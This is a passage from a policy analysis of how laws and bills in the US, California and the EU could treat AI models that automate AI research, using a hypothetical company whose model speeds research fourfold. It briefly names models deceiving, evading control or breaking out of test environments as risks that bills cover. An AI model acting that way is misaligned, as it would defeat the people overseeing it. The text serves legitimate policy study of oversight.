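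Lawmakers could also widen the definition of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, left the words "single incident" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Under that wording, a developer would have to consider damage that built up over months. But the definition would still cover only foreseeable deaths, serious injuries or property damage, so acceleration alone would remain outside it.

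### Regulating an ingredient

Other laws regulate dangerous precursors before anyone is hurt. EU Regulation 2019/1148 restricts chemicals that can be used to make explosives, without requiring proof that a buyer is planning to make a bomb. Members of the public may not buy or possess hydrogen peroxide at a concentration above 12% unless their country runs a licensing scheme and grants them a licence. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

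The comparison is partly apt. Hydrogen peroxide is harmless in most of its uses, such as bleaching hair, and most automated research is probably harmless too. In both cases, a regulator who waits for evidence of a specific attack may act too late.

However, there is no agreed way to measure the speed of research as a laboratory can measure a 12% concentration of hydrogen peroxide. Investigators also know how the chemical can be made into a bomb, because the men who attacked London's transport network in 2005 used it, but nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to fast AI research. The EU's ban applies only to the public, and businesses can still buy the chemical for their work. An AI developer is much more like a chemical company than a member of the public, so a law that copied the regulation closely would exempt it.

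The reporting duty applies better to automated AI research than the ban does. A shop can report a strange order without accusing anyone of terrorism, and the authorities can investigate while there is still time. Similarly, a developer could report that its models now do most of its research without admitting that this is dangerous.

### What to measure

Any such duty needs a test for when research has sped up enough to matter. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist, and that the proposal used single sentences to cover work that would take years.

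People who measure AI progress disagree about whether it has accelerated. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both findings could be accurate for the tests used. A company whose legal duties depended on the answer would have a reason to prefer tests that showed less acceleration.

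The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose a law applies when a company's research becomes twice as fast as in the previous year. A company whose research speeds up 1.9-fold every year never meets that condition, although after three years it is almost seven times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but gets harder to apply over time, because by 2030 few people will be able to say how long a given project would have taken in 2024.

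A loosely worded law could also cover ordinary tools. CSET notes that some observers see the early stages of a feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see only people using software in work they still direct. A code-completion program speeds up AI research a little, and so does a better compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. A law that applied to anything that "accelerates AI development" would cover both.

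Legislators could avoid most of these problems by applying the duty only to frontier developers and using a narrower measure than speed, such as the share of research work that no human reviews. This measure would exclude the code-completion program, since the programmer reads each line, and it would need no baseline year. It would also more closely track the gap between research and checking, which is the actual worry. A company could lower its reported share by having staff approve changes they had not read, so a regulator would also need to know how much time reviewers spent on each change.

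Some people who take the problem seriously don't want a rule yet. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball complains that the public has to rely mostly on faith in the companies. He nevertheless opposes safety standards for now, because he doubts that policymakers could design them well. That doubt is a good reason to avoid a detailed numerical limit, but a weaker reason to avoid asking companies for information, since policymakers would need better information to design any rule.

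### Listing acceleration as a risk

The simplest way to name acceleration as a hazard is to list it among the risks that companies must assess, as the first draft of the EU code did. The draft's wording would have covered acceleration by itself.

Adding "automating AI research" to the list of conduct in California's SB 53 would achieve little, because the other conditions would still apply. The developer would have to foresee more than 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss in a single incident in which a model was automating research, and research seldom hurts anyone while it is going on. To cover the test case, the legislature would have to create a separate category with no casualty threshold.

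A better category might be research that outpaces the developer's ability to test its models. The company in the test case would then have to assess its testing backlog, and a company without one could say so. The duty would also apply while the company was still using model A, before it trained a successor that might fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

A bill in Congress comes close to listing automated research as a hazard, but it concerns only military suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, defines "covered incident" to include materially concerning behaviour by a model, even if no injury or loss results. Its examples include deception, a greater capability for cyber offence, and "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems".

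Suppose the company in the test case also supplies A to the Department of Defense. A's research would arguably be a covered incident if the company had not told the department about it. The company could object that the list ends with "other behavior that poses a significant risk", which suggests that the listed examples must also pose a significant risk. It could also avoid the problem by disclosing the research beforehand, since the definition applies only to behaviour that a supplier has not previously disclosed.

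### Requiring a report

With a reporting trigger, the law would not have to decide whether acceleration is dangerous. A company would have to tell the government when its research reached a certain speed, perhaps twice the 2024 pace, and again at each further doubling. In the test case, the company would have reported twice by the time it reached a fourfold speed-up. Research speed is difficult to measure, however, and none of the bills discussed here appears to set a numerical threshold.

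The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) uses words instead. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, and Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* gives AI systems' growing ability to accelerate their own development as one reason for the bill. A developer would have seven days to report evidence that a model meets all of these conditions:

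- the Secretary of Commerce has designated it as a covered model;
- it has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research or improvement of advanced AI;
- it did so "when unprompted";
- the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The last condition, which IFP leaves out when it quotes the clause, is much easier to meet than SB 53's definition because "implications" is broader than "harm" and the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. But a developer that reasonably believed its research was under control would not have to report it.

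The word "unprompted" may exclude the test case. Staff told A to do the research, so in the ordinary sense they prompted it. The drafters may have meant a model that starts improving AI systems on its own initiative, or one that needs no step-by-step instructions. On the first reading, the bill would cover an agent that spent an afternoon on an experiment nobody had asked for, but not a company that deliberately handed most of its research to AI. If the aim is to learn about acceleration, the drafters should remove the word.

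The bill would encourage candour by restricting how the government could use a report. Agencies could not use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day the violation continued. The public would not see the reports. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no amendments since the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June.

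IFP, by contrast, wants companies to publish figures on automation, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed and how often humans review each type of task, but does not recommend requiring this by law. It thinks legal duties should cover how companies manage the risks. Voluntary publication would spare companies from having to reveal commercially sensitive figures, but the least forthcoming company could publish nothing, and governments may need its figures most. Requiring companies to report a few figures confidentially, as Moran proposes for incidents, seems a reasonable compromise.

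### Testing for the ability

The US government has already treated automated AI research as a capability to test for. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI directed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites the memorandum among documents that highlight AI developing better AI as a key concern.

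The memorandum's wording was narrower. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it could carry out malicious behaviour by itself, and whether it could automate the development of other models *with such capabilities*. In the test case, A's research would matter only if B was likely to have one of the other dangerous abilities. A model that made AI research four times faster and produced a harmless successor would not have been covered.

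It is also unclear how much of the memorandum still applies. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and ordered a review of actions taken under that order.

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have proposed a broader measure, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It names AI research directly and does not require the resulting model to be dangerous, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that now evaluates frontier models, to track how well AI systems develop later models on their own. Federal tests before deployment would have to measure this ability.

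The tests would give A a score on set tasks, but that score would not show how much faster the whole company works. If B never left the company, a test before deployment might not happen. The bill's other main provision is more useful here because evaluators could ask a company that has a testing agreement with the government for its internal figures on AI-driven development. These would include estimates of the work done without human review and the methods behind those estimates. If the company in the test case had signed such an agreement and the evaluators asked, it would have to explain its fourfold speed-up.

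### Limiting the pace

The most demanding option is a power to slow research down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. A rule of this kind restricts the result rather than the research, so the company in the test case could use A as much as it liked, provided that B did not reach the specified level too soon.

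Anthropic has moved towards this option, though not consistently. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for automated AI research alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that by October the company was circulating a draft federal bill with a narrower power to block models. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

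Acceleration alone would have fallen far short of that standard. The two positions are compatible, because a law can require tests for an ability without letting the government block a model that has it. But the draft angered AI safety advocates, who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change the draft.

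*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Under this limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

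A waiting period avoids the need to measure speed, because a regulator has to know only when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards. Anthropic's version applies to research aimed at "improving the capabilities of future AI models", so staff could still use the new model for safety work or medicine. Safety research will sometimes be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Making a model better at following instructions, for instance, improves both its safety and its usefulness.

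The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company has cut its cycle from six months to six and a half weeks, a fourfold speed-up, and does no work on the next model during the wait.

| Waiting period | Time between models | Speed-up that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 weeks | 4 times |
| 14 days | 8.5 weeks | About 3 times |
| 60 days | 15 weeks | About 1.7 times |
| 90 days | 19 weeks | About 1.3 times |

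In practice, the wait would slow the company less than this, because it could keep working with its previous model. If testing takes two months, testers could finish during a 60-day wait but would get through less than a quarter of the work in 14 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the voluntary wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. A wait of this length would not be enough for someone who thinks the next few models could be catastrophic.

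Other critics worry about going too far. IFP argues that any policy should avoid disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries or creating an agency that somebody could misuse. It warns that limits enforced only in the United States might help Chinese companies. Lifland and colleagues expect a partly opposite effect, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Which effect is larger depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work, which outsiders can only estimate.

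### The three main bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that SAFE is the first to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The Moran and Whitesides bills had already named automated research, but neither would let the government limit it.

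The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on either how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The company in the test case could therefore face a limit even though it had harmed nobody. But capabilities may not grow as fast as research does. If good ideas become harder to find, a company might do four times as much research while its models improve only twice as fast. A limit on capabilities would then apply later than one might expect from the company's own figures, and CAISI might do better to limit inputs, such as computing power, or to require human review.

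The sponsors have not presented the bill mainly as a response to automated research. The November announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions models that break out of test environments but not models that build other models.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the company in the test case never released B, it would not need that approval, however fast its research went. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, though like the other two it would let the government block dangerous models.

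In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked the Senate for more than this. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), called for mandatory independent tests before companies deploy models, both internally and externally. It did not mention AI research, but a test before internal use would at least give someone outside the company a chance to examine a model before it started building another.

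| Proposal | What it names | Effect on acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | Models in training and evaluation | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Internal use | None without a catastrophic risk or incident |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | None while B stays inside the company |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | AI research | Possibly an incident, if a military supplier has not disclosed it |
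| AI Incident Reporting Act | AI research | A report, if the model acted "unprompted" and the developer sees serious implications |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI research | Evaluators could ask for the company's figures |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, inputs to development and human oversight | The government could limit it |

None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so California could still add acceleration to SB 53 if Congress passed one of them. California may have a reason not to wait, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures other than its emergency powers would take 18 months to come into effect. In that time, the company in the test case would do as much research as it used to do in six years. The Commerce Secretary would gain the emergency powers almost immediately, but Jacobs describes them as a way to stop models that pose a serious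 and immediate danger, which acceleration alone does not.
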